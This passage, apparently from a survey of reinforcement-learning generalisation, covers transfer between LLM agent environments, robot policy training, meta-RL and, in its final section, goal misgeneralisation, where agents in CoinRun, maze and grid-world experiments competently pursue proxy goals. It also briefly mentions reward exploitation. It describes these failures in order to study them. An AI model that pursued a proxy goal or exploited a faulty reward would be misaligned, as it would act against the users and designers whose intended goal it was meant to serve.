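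The model initially succeeded almost never in SciWorld, even after extensive reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore gave it a supervised warm-up on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with a model's own episodes from ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained it with GRPO for 150 steps. These are the resulting success rates on one attempt, in percent, with bold marking the training environment:

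| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Training in one environment lowered scores in all the others, whereas most such scores rose in the experiments by Xi and colleagues, who used a different family of models. Training on SciWorld generalised best, but it still lowered scores in the other three environments by an average of 2.2 points. The average loss was 3.7 points after training on Sokoban, 4.7 after WebShop and 6.7 after ALFWorld.

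Sokoban's position is surprising because the puzzle looks nothing like the other tasks. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, yet the model scored 13.0% in SciWorld after training in Sokoban and 10.0% after training in ALFWorld. The researchers conclude that realism matters less than two other properties. *State information richness* is the amount of information the agent has to process at each step, which they measured by the average number of characters in an observation. *Planning complexity* is the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions, which they measured by the average length of an episode, counting every failure as 50 steps:

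| Environment | Characters per observation | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

SciWorld and Sokoban have long observations and long episodes, while WebShop has shorter episodes and ALFWorld has shorter observations. But four environments are too few to establish the pattern, and the researchers call this evidence indicative. ALFWorld and SciWorld also differ in episode length by only 1.5 steps.

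ALFWorld might have done more damage because the model learned more there, gaining 60.6 points against 35.7 in Sokoban. To check this, the researchers doubled the training in Sokoban, which raised the gain there to more than 65 points. The model then scored 36.9% in WebShop, still better than the 30.5% after ALFWorld. But its SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, slightly below the 10.0% after ALFWorld, so part of Sokoban's advantage did come from the model having learned less there.

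### Irrelevant detail, warm-up and reasoning

The researchers tested richness more directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training episodes. In ALFWorld, the text might mention a blue wall or a monitor showing a random shopping page. The task, actions and reward stayed the same. Since the extra text varied independently of the correct action, the agent had to learn to ignore it, much as the agents in Weltevrede and colleagues' grid learned to ignore the background colour.

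Adding irrelevant text to the training observations improved 11 of 15 scores in unfamiliar environments. After training in WebShop, the warmed-up model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld with the added text and 17.0% without it, compared with 21.9% before training. This was the only one of the 15 scores to exceed its pre-training value, so the text mainly reduced how far scores fell. The text made observations both longer and more varied, and it is unclear from this experiment which change helped. Too much irrelevant text made the training tasks harder to learn.

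The warm-up is the mid-training stage discussed earlier, which preserved skills it covered and put others at risk. Comparison with a model that skipped this stage shows how large both effects were. This model had first received 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, because otherwise it would hardly ever have succeeded there. The warm-up covered WebShop and ALFWorld but not Sokoban:

| Trained in | Tested in | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
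|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |

The warm-up episodes from WebShop and ALFWorld included failures as well as successes, so experience of how an environment responds may be enough to protect the skills a model uses there. A developer who does not know where an agent will work can therefore reduce the risk of losing such skills by making the warm-up data as broad as possible.

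Explicit reasoning, in which the model writes out its thinking before each action, had some of the largest effects. When the researchers disabled it during training and testing, the warmed-up model trained in ALFWorld scored 1.0% in WebShop, compared with 30.5% with reasoning. This weakness did not show in the training environment. When trained in Sokoban, the warmed-up model gained more there without reasoning (60.7 points, compared with 35.7 with it), but then scored lower in ALFWorld (9.2%, compared with 20.0%). The researchers suggest that a model without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment. Reasoning did not always help. After training in WebShop, the warmed-up model scored 9.0% in Sokoban with reasoning and 12.5% without it.

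### Training robots on more objects and scenes

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, varied the number of training tasks for a simulated robot arm. They started from $\pi_{0.5}$, a pre-trained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each task was to pick up a particular object in a particular scene, such as a box in a kitchen. The training sets contained 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks, with as many scenes for each object as there were objects. The base model succeeded about 30% of the time on every set, so the larger sets were not easier.

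The researchers compared three ways of learning from the robot's attempts:

- *Imitation of successes* discards failed episodes and trains the model to reproduce its actions in the successful ones.
- *Best-of-N* leaves the model unchanged and trains a critic on all episodes. At each decision, the model proposes 32 short sequences of movements, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimated value.
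- *Off-policy generative policy optimization* (OGPO) also trains a critic, then changes the model so that it produces movements with higher estimated values.

After training on a single task, the robot improved modestly at best in unseen scenes and got worse with unseen objects. With more tasks, both methods that use a critic began to generalise. Their success rate rose by up to 58 percentage points in unseen scenes, from about 30% to 88%, and by up to 39 points with unseen objects, from about 29% to 68%. Imitation generalised much less, and after 64 training tasks it lowered success with unseen objects by 10.6 points, to about 18%.

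To separate the two kinds of variety, the researchers trained the robot on one object in up to 16 scenes, or on up to eight objects with one scene each. More scenes helped most in new scenes, and more objects helped most with new objects. But training on eight objects beat the base model in both tests, while training on one object in 16 scenes barely beat it on unseen objects. A new scene mainly changes what the robot sees, whereas a new object may need a different grip. By analogy, the shopping agent might learn more from shops with different checkout procedures than from shops that differ only in colour.

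Best-of-N gives the clearest evidence for why critics helped, because the model that proposes the movements stays the same. Any improvement must come from the critic's ability to rank those movements in scenes and with objects it has never encountered. The critic helped the robot pick up a knife more after practice with a spatula than after practice with a box, a pattern that imitation did not show. A critic also learns from failed attempts, so it can distinguish a good grip from a bad one, while imitation copies every movement in a successful episode, including any that did not help.

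Imitation also changed the whole model, whereas OGPO changed only the part that produces movements, which could explain some of the difference in forgetting. When the researchers restricted imitation to that part, the loss with unseen objects shrank from 10.6 points to 2.2. But restricted imitation improved only marginally on its training tasks, so the restriction does not explain why OGPO learned so much more.

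The averages hide large differences between objects. Expanding the training set from 64 to 144 tasks added bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. Success with perfume atomisers, which were not in training, then rose from 42% to 58% for OGPO and from 29% to 42% for best-of-N. With wine bottles, best-of-N rose from 24% to 44%, but OGPO rose only from 9% to 12%, well below the base model. OGPO, which changes the model, gave better results overall, but best-of-N, which leaves it unchanged, was safer for at least one object that differed from those in training.

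A critic can help on a first attempt because it compares movements before the robot makes any of them. Korniak and colleagues used a critic trained on 64 tasks as the starting point for learning new ones. At first it gave a much higher success rate than an untrained critic, but the untrained one caught up after one round of practice and then overtook it. The early advantage would still help a robot that gets only one attempt.

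Neither imitation nor best-of-N generalised on LIBERO, another set of simulated robot tasks. Its unseen tasks often required completely different movements and goals from those in training. Even with 64 training tasks, best-of-N left the base model's performance on unseen tasks roughly unchanged, while imitation reduced it substantially. All of these experiments were simulated, so they do not measure how well the methods would work on physical robots.

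### Extrapolating from one context

When designers know how a scenario's settings affect its physics, they can sometimes calculate what would happen in new scenarios without simulating them. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, call their version *context-enhanced* learning. It starts from steps recorded in one training context $c_0$ and uses derivatives to estimate their outcomes in a nearby context $c_0 + \Delta c$. If a step ended in state $s'$ with reward $r$, the estimates are

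$$\bar{s}' = s' + \frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\Delta c,\qquad \bar{r}=r+\Big(\frac{\partial R}{\partial c}+\frac{\partial R}{\partial s'}\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\Big)\Delta c$$

where $f$ is the function that gives the next state and $R$ is the reward function. The reward needs two corrections, because the context can change it both directly and through the next state.

A one-dimensional version of their simplest test shows how this works. A vehicle at position $s$ moves by its action $a$ plus a wind $c$, so $s' = s + a + c$, and its reward is $s'c$. In training, the wind is 0.5. From position 0, an action of 1 takes the vehicle to 1.5 and earns 0.75. For a wind of 0.6, the method estimates a position of 1.6 and a reward of 0.75 + (1.5 + 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.95. The true reward is 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the error is 0.01. For a wind of 0.7, which is twice as far from the training context, the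 estimate is 1.15 and the true reward is 1.19, so the error is 0.04, four times as large.

Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in estimated future return also grows at most with the square of this distance, given enough discounting and sufficiently smooth dynamics and rewards. A policy that is nearly optimal for the estimated contexts is then nearly optimal for the real ones. Malik and colleagues had shown that, in the worst case, similarity between environments is not enough for efficient generalisation. Chapman and colleagues' method also requires information about how the dynamics and rewards change with the context.

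The researchers tested the extrapolation method on several simulated control tasks, including a pendulum with varying gravity and a four-legged robot that had to run in different directions. They compared it with domain randomisation over nearby contexts, which had the advantage of real episodes from those contexts. The two usually performed about equally well, and both generally beat ordinary training in a single context. However, ordinary training did best for a running robot with a target speed above 2.6, so extrapolation doesn't improve performance at every distance from the training context.

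The agent must also be able to observe the context, and the procedure for creating new data assumes deterministic transitions. Gravity and friction often meet the smoothness condition, but a shop's returns policy does not, because an order is either refundable or final, and a derivative cannot describe the jump between the two.

### Scenarios the designer cannot generate

None of these methods can go beyond the range of scenarios their designers define. The guarantee for minimax regret covers only levels in the teacher's range. A maze generator that has no doors will never produce a locked door, however badly the agent would handle one. ACCEL can rearrange walls in ways that nobody planned, but its edits use the same building blocks. Context-enhanced learning can estimate the effect of stronger gravity only if gravity is one of the settings.

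Widening the range brings back the problem of finding useful levels. Rutherford and colleagues warn that when the range is vast, random generation may rarely produce even a valid level. Learned world models might produce scenarios that no designer wrote, but those scenarios would probably still depend on the models' training data. If every simulated shop accepts returns, the shopping agent can practise in millions of them without ever facing a purchase it cannot undo.

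## Can an agent work out a new situation during its first attempt?

An agent that remembers the episode so far can adapt before the episode ends, as the shopping agent does when it changes its query after a failed search. But memory helps only if the policy uses it well, and standard training often provides no incentive to learn such a policy.

### Hidden facts in plain view

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate the problem with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. Every zoo provides a hand-drawn map that identifies the otter enclosure. The robot can follow the map or peek through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so following the map gets more reward than peeking. But if the robot reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would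 do better to peek in a new zoo, even though it learned in training to follow the map instead.

The map contains all the information the robot needs, but several ways of reading maps may fit all the training zoos and still give different locations for the otters in a new one. The robot cannot tell which reading is right, so the otters' location is effectively hidden from it.

A decision process in which the agent cannot observe the whole state is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues define an *epistemic POMDP*, in which the hidden part is whatever the agent's training has left uncertain. It starts from a prior probability for each possible environment $M$. Here $M$ covers all scenarios, seen and unseen, so in the example each $M$ is one way of reading every map. The training data $D$ rule out some environments and leave a posterior distribution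 $P(M|D)$. Each episode draws one environment from this distribution and keeps it fixed, without telling the agent which it is. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return at test time is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M|D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

The policy that maximises this average may not be the best policy for any individual environment. For example, the robot should peek because it doesn't know the right way to read maps, but it would never need to peek if it did.

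### Two types of level and two tries

Suppose an unseen level is type A with probability 60% and type B with probability 40%. The agent cannot tell the types apart, each type needs a different action, and an episode allows two tries. Three policies then have these chances of success:

| Policy | On the first try | Within two tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 60% | 60% |
| Choose A with probability 60% on each try | 52% | 76% |
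| Choose A, then B if A fails | 60% | 100% |

The random policy fails twice with probability 0.4² = 0.16 in a type A level and 0.6² = 0.36 in a type B level, so it succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. No policy without memory can do better, because a memoryless policy that chooses A with probability $q$ succeeds with probability $0.6[1-(1-q)^2]+0.4[1-q^2]$, which is highest at $q = 0.6$. Remembering the first try therefore adds another 24 percentage points. Randomising also lowers success on the first try from 60% to 52%.

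Ghosh and colleagues show that this pattern is general. The best policy in an epistemic POMDP usually depends on what has happened so far in the episode, and the best policy without memory is usually partly random. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is not a reliable substitute, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each situation.

### Why memorised levels do not teach switching

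Now suppose the agent trains on 200 levels and memorises the type of each. It succeeds on its first try every time, so it never has to choose an action after a failure. A policy that would switch after a failure and one that would repeat the failed action both earn the maximum return. The policy gradient contains no term for a second try, so it provides no training signal for switching.

An agent with memory could learn to switch while it still fails, before it has memorised the levels. But as it memorises them, the failures and the reward for switching both disappear. An agent without memory could not learn to switch at any stage.

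Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images of clothing from ten categories. The agent guessed an image's category until it was right, for up to 20 guesses, and lost one point for each wrong guess. They trained it on 10,000 images with DQN, a method that picks the action with the highest estimated value. On a new image, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses, losing 20 points. An agent that tried the categories from most to least likely, and so lost at most nine points, performed equally well in training and better on new images. So did an agent that guessed at random after its first mistake.

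One remedy is to keep the type uncertain during training. If every episode used a new level whose appearance gave no clue to its type, 40% of first tries would fail no matter how long the agent trained, and switching would earn more reward. The key-and-chest game met this condition because the agent could not see whether the lock had changed.

When training levels are limited, designers can imitate the uncertainty by training several policies on different samples of those levels. LEEP, a method from Ghosh and colleagues, trains four policies this way, using random samples, and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the results to sum to one. As a result, it strongly favours an action when the policies agree on it and spreads probability across actions when they disagree.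 Suppose there are only two policies and two actions, A and B. If both policies choose A with probability 0.9, the combined policy does too. If one chooses A and the other chooses B, each with probability 0.9, the combined policy chooses A and B with equal probability.

With 200 training levels in each of four Procgen games, LEEP earned higher returns than PPO on unseen levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the maze game, PPO did worse on unseen mazes than an untrained policy, while LEEP did not. But LEEP's combined policy has no memory, so it could do no better than 76% in the two-type example.

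### Inferring hidden physics from a few steps

Other methods add a memory designed to identify one kind of hidden fact, such as gravity or the weight of a robot's load. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) uses a network called a context encoder. The encoder turns a list of steps from the current episode, each made up of a state, an action and the next state, into a short list of numbers that the policy receives as an extra input. At the first step there is nothing to encode, so the policy receives zeros and has to act without information about the hidden physics.

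Earlier methods trained the encoder separately from the policy, to predict how the environment would respond to any action. Ndir and colleagues train the two together. They argue that an agent with a single attempt needs only the facts that affect its existing behaviour, whereas an agent with time to practise might use a fuller description to develop new behaviour. They report that their method generalised better than earlier context-learning methods in several simulated control tasks.

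How soon an agent can identify the physics depends on what it does. A pendulum that hangs still looks the same under strong and weak gravity, and only moving it reveals the difference. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, accordingly assume in their proof that the agent explores enough for different contexts to produce distinguishable results. They also assume that the physics varies smoothly and that the influence of past steps fades at a rate $\lambda$. An encoder can then capture all but a fraction $\delta$ of the information about the context from a window whose length is of the order of

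$$K \sim \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}$$

Cutting the missing fraction from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the window. A short window is enough only if the agent survives it. A robot on ice, for example, may fall before it has worked out how slippery the surface is.

### Meta-reinforcement learning

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent to adapt to new scenarios, without requiring its designers to specify which facts it should look for. In the usual form, the agent plays several episodes in a row in each training scenario and keeps its memory from one to the next. Training maximises the total return over all $n$ episodes:

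$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i)$$

Exploring may earn nothing in the first episode, but training makes it more likely if what the agent finds raises its return in the second. The agent can therefore learn how to explore from reward alone. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it adapts to a new scenario through its memory.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe two landmark systems in this approach. RL² (2016) used standard reinforcement learning to train an agent with a recurrent neural network whose internal state carried information across episodes. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) applied meta-reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, with a curriculum of suitably difficult tasks, and adapted to complex held-out tasks about as quickly as people do. Its developers observed that it always tried to maximise the return of the current episode. Norman and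 Clune see this as a possible weakness because some scenarios reward an agent for sacrificing return in early episodes, but it is an advantage for an agent that gets only one episode.

Training an agent to maximise reward summed over episodes does not guarantee that it learns to explore. Norman and Clune tested RL² on a set of slot-machine arms, one of which always paid more than the average arm but less than the best. Early in training, the agent cannot yet use what it discovers, so trying other arms lowers its total reward. Training then discourages exploration, so the agent never learns to exploit a better arm. RL² earned an average of 56.1, less than half the 116.8 earned by UCB-1, a standard hand-designed exploration rule.

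Their own method, First-Explore, trains one policy to gather information and another to use it. The exploring policy gets credit only for improving the other policy's later return, so poor early exploitation does not teach it to avoid exploring. The combined agent explores for a fixed number of episodes, then exploits in the rest. It earned 127.7 on the slot machines, but it does not try to maximise its return during the exploring episodes.

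### LaMer and the first attempt

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to language models in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task, stopping once it succeeds. Each attempt begins from the same starting state. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The reflection and a record of the failed attempt are then added to its input.

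Reward from a later attempt also counts towards the actions and reflections that preceded it, with a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt. If success is worth 1 on the first attempt, it is worth 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning using GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

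| Task and method | First attempt | Within two attempts | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper, GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop, GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop, LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

LaMer solved far more tasks than GiGPO within three attempts, but on the first attempt it scored 7.9 points lower in MineSweeper and 5.6 points lower in WebShop. The GiGPO agents in this comparison could not remember their earlier attempts. Giving them the same kind of memory as LaMer raised their three-attempt score to 47.9% in Sokoban and 60.4% in MineSweeper but lowered it slightly in WebShop, so memory alone does not explain LaMer's advantage.

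Jiang and colleagues also tested unfamiliar kinds of task in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They trained agents to place an object, examine one under a light, clean one and heat one, then tested them on cooling an object and placing two. LaMer scored 81.0% on the cooling tasks, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 50.2% on the two-object tasks, compared with 36.0%. The researchers do not specify which attempt these scores refer to. If the scores count success within three attempts, as the paper's headline results do, LaMer may have had little or no advantage on the first.

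### When later attempts count, the first may suffer

Training an agent to maximise reward over several attempts can lower its success on the first. Suppose a door has ten possible codes, all equally likely, and a note in another room gives the right one, but reading it uses up the rest of the attempt. An agent with only one attempt should guess, which succeeds 10% of the time. With two attempts and LaMer's discount of 0.6, guessing both times has an expected discounted reward of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16, while reading the note first gives 0.6. Training over two attempts therefore favours reading the note, even though the agent then always fails its first attempt.

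LaMer's MineSweeper scores show a similar trade-off between first-attempt and later success. Weighting new successes on each attempt by the discount gives LaMer 0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080 ≈ 0.60, compared with 0.54 for GiGPO. LaMer is better by the discounted measure it is trained on, but GiGPO is the better choice for a user who needs success on the first attempt.

The researchers attribute LaMer's pattern of scores to exploration in early attempts, and its agents did vary their actions more than GiGPO's. Another possible cause is that LaMer had less practice at first attempts. To equalise the amount of training, the researchers gave LaMer 8 series of up to three attempts per task and GiGPO 24 separate attempts, so LaMer had only a third as many first attempts.

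The loss did not occur when Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. LaMer did better on the first attempt in both games they tested, scoring 17.6% against 5.9% in Sokoban and 47.7% against 39.1% in MineSweeper. Learning to explore may also have improved how these agents played within a single attempt.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, put more weight on the last attempt. They reward each attempt for its improvement over the one before. Over three attempts, the undiscounted total is

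$$R_1+(R_2-R_1)+(R_3-R_2)=R_3$$

so success on the first two attempts adds nothing. Their training also applies LaMer's discount, which restores some weight to the earlier attempts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has no incentive to do well in the first two attempts and may trail other methods there. In Sokoban, its success rate rose from 40.6% at first to 77.3%, and in WebShop it rose from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth attempt.

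Yang and colleagues also ran LaMer themselves, using the same base model but allowing it to reason at length. LaMer scored 68.8% in Sokoban, against 71.9% for GiGPO, and 70.3% in WebShop, against 79.7% for GiGPO. LaMer's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on the training setup. Yang and colleagues describe these scores as results for the final attempt, but elsewhere they define success as solving the task at least once in a series of attempts, so it is unclear what the scores measure.

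Some methods can help only after the first attempt. In *Meta-TTL* (2026), a second language model reads the record of earlier attempts and writes new instructions for the agent. Only these instructions carry over between attempts, so the first attempt does not benefit from earlier experience of the task.

First-attempt success can depend on how an attempt is defined. The policy that switches from A to B succeeds 100% of the time if an episode includes both tries, but its first-attempt success is 60% if each try is a separate episode. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) trains an agent to search, reflect and search again over several episodes, without being told at test time whether an answer was right. If the searches have no side effects and the user receives only the last answer, the whole series is a single attempt for the user. The agent could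 then use its early searches to explore without giving the user a worse answer.

For an agent that will get one real attempt, training can apply the same principle within a single episode. This requires an agent that remembers its steps, training scenarios whose hidden facts vary, and a reward that depends only on that episode's result. Exploration then earns reward only if it helps before the episode ends. The shopping agent would learn to open the size chart before buying, but it would have no incentive to buy the wrong jacket to find out how the sizes run.

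### Safe probes and costly ones

An agent can safely gather information during an attempt if looking changes nothing important and leaves enough time to act on what it learns. The zookeeper can look through a window without entering the enclosure. In WebShop, the agent can read a product's price, sizes and reviews before it buys. Asking a person for help may also meet both conditions.

Even harmless probes use up time. One ALFWorld room has 18 places where an object might be, and Yang and colleagues allowed their agents ten turns per episode. An agent in that room cannot search every place, so it still has to judge where to look first.

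In MineSweeper, the agent opens cells on a board of 36 that hides three mines, and hitting a mine ends the game. The first cell is always safe, but every later choice carries a risk. If opening the first cell reveals no others, a random second choice has a 3/35 (about 9%) chance of hitting a mine. Each open cell shows how many mines are next to it, so careful reasoning can make later choices safer, but the agent sometimes has to guess. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible from the start, so the agent can work out the consequences of a push before making it. Experimenting instead could leave a box permanently stuck in a corner.

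Whether a risky probe is worthwhile depends on how much it reveals and how bad failure would be. In the earlier two-type example, now with only one try, choosing A succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose a probe reveals the type but ends the episode in failure with probability $f$. Probing first then succeeds with probability $1-f$, so it is better whenever $f$ is below 40%. But if the return is 1 for success, 0 for a wrong choice and −10 for a failed probe, probing has an expected return of $(1-f)-10f$, which exceeds the 0.6 from choosing A only if $f$ is below about 3.6%.

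An agent's willingness to probe therefore depends on the consequences of failure in training. LaMer's agents could hit a mine and start again on the same board, losing one of their three attempts. The same readiness to take risks could be a serious fault in an agent that cannot start again.

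## When does a capable agent pursue the wrong goal in a new situation?

Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Suppose a "Best match" badge marked the right jacket in all fifty training shops, but the fifty-first shop has a new search box and puts the badge on its most profitable jacket. An agent that learned to look for the badge may still search, pick a size and pay without a mistake, but buy the customer the wrong jacket. An agent that cannot operate the search box buys nothing, which is a failure of competence rather than goal misgeneralisation.

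The reward was correct here, because it was 1 only for a jacket that fitted the request. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent exploiting a faulty reward scores highly on it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it trained on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an agent can have both problems if its designers specify the goal imperfectly and training then generalises it badly.

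Helping an agent stay competent in new situations can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of its environment and a learned model of the reward. Improving the environment model would probably make the agent more competent in new situations, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will plan more effectively towards the wrong goal. Similarly, a badge-seeking agent that learned to handle more kinds of checkout would buy the wrong jacket in more shops.

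### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues describe their experiments as the first demonstrations of the problem. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, all with the coin at the far right. Cobbe and colleagues' deeper network had almost closed its generalisation gap with 16,000 levels, so these agents had ample practice at unfamiliar layouts. When tested on levels with the coin in a random accessible place, the agents still dodged the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

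According to Langosco and colleagues, this failure requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that work in new levels, since an agent that had memorised one sequence of moves would break down. There must also be a *proxy*, another goal that coincides with the intended one in training but not in the test. Varying the layout of the levels helps to create the first condition, but only varying the coin's position removes the second. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably, and placing it at random more often helped further.

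*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. In the changed levels, the agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it was probably hitting the coin by accident on its way to the end. Varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere in a test level.

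Such accidents make the share of coins collected a poor measure of what an agent pursues. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent in the paper, ACE, goes back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent gets stuck. However, ACE kept learning on the test levels, although without any reward, so its result is not evidence about a first attempt.

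### Several goals can fit the same behaviour

An agent that runs to the end of a level might have learned to move right or to reach the wall there. To distinguish between these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The critic's estimates of future return, however, were highest just before the agent passed the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same rewards, so inspecting a critic may not reveal what the policy will do.

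In some cases, it is unclear which behaviour is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines rather than yellow objects, and the training rewards were equally consistent with both goals.

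A proxy can also be a useful step towards the real goal. In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons that showed its inventory in the corner of the screen.

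To define the failure precisely, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. One is that the policy pursues some goal $R$, and the other is that it is a "device", a rule that turns observations into actions without aiming at anything:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ gives the prior probability of each goal or device. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. The researchers checked the definition on scripted paths in a small grid. The probability of a goal-directed policy was over 99.9% for paths that led straight to the goal's old position, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route. They acknowledge that the calculation soon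 becomes intractable in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, with at most a little further tuning. Otherwise, they would classify the failure as lost competence. Neither definition requires the network to represent its goal explicitly.

### Following a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it was often accompanied by a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared.

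When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. They then restored its view and gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere next. The agent skilfully followed this partner past the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a return of 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the result worse.

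The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it had enough information to notice the problem and look for the right order itself. But its training partners had always been right, so it had never gained anything by abandoning one. Similarly, an agent that has memorised its training levels never learns to switch after a failure, because it never gained anything by switching in training. The first agent's developers have suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

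An agent's own success can also put it in an unfamiliar situation. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world where collecting an apple gave a reward of 1 and touching a monster gave a reward of −1. A shield gave no reward but destroyed the next monster to touch the agent. Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

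In a second grid world, an agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. The agent learned continuously, and its environment was never reset. Early on, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so it became good enough to remove nearly every tree. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In versions where trees could not regrow on a bare grid, the agent wiped them out permanently.

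Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of these examples to produce the failure, so the examples do not show how common the failure is. The agent with the partner is more informative about this because it came from another project that was not trying to demonstrate the problem.

### How a wrong goal can pass training

Placing the coin at random in a few training levels helped the CoinRun agents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) examines when such counterexamples are too rare to have an effect. Its main example is a simulated mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

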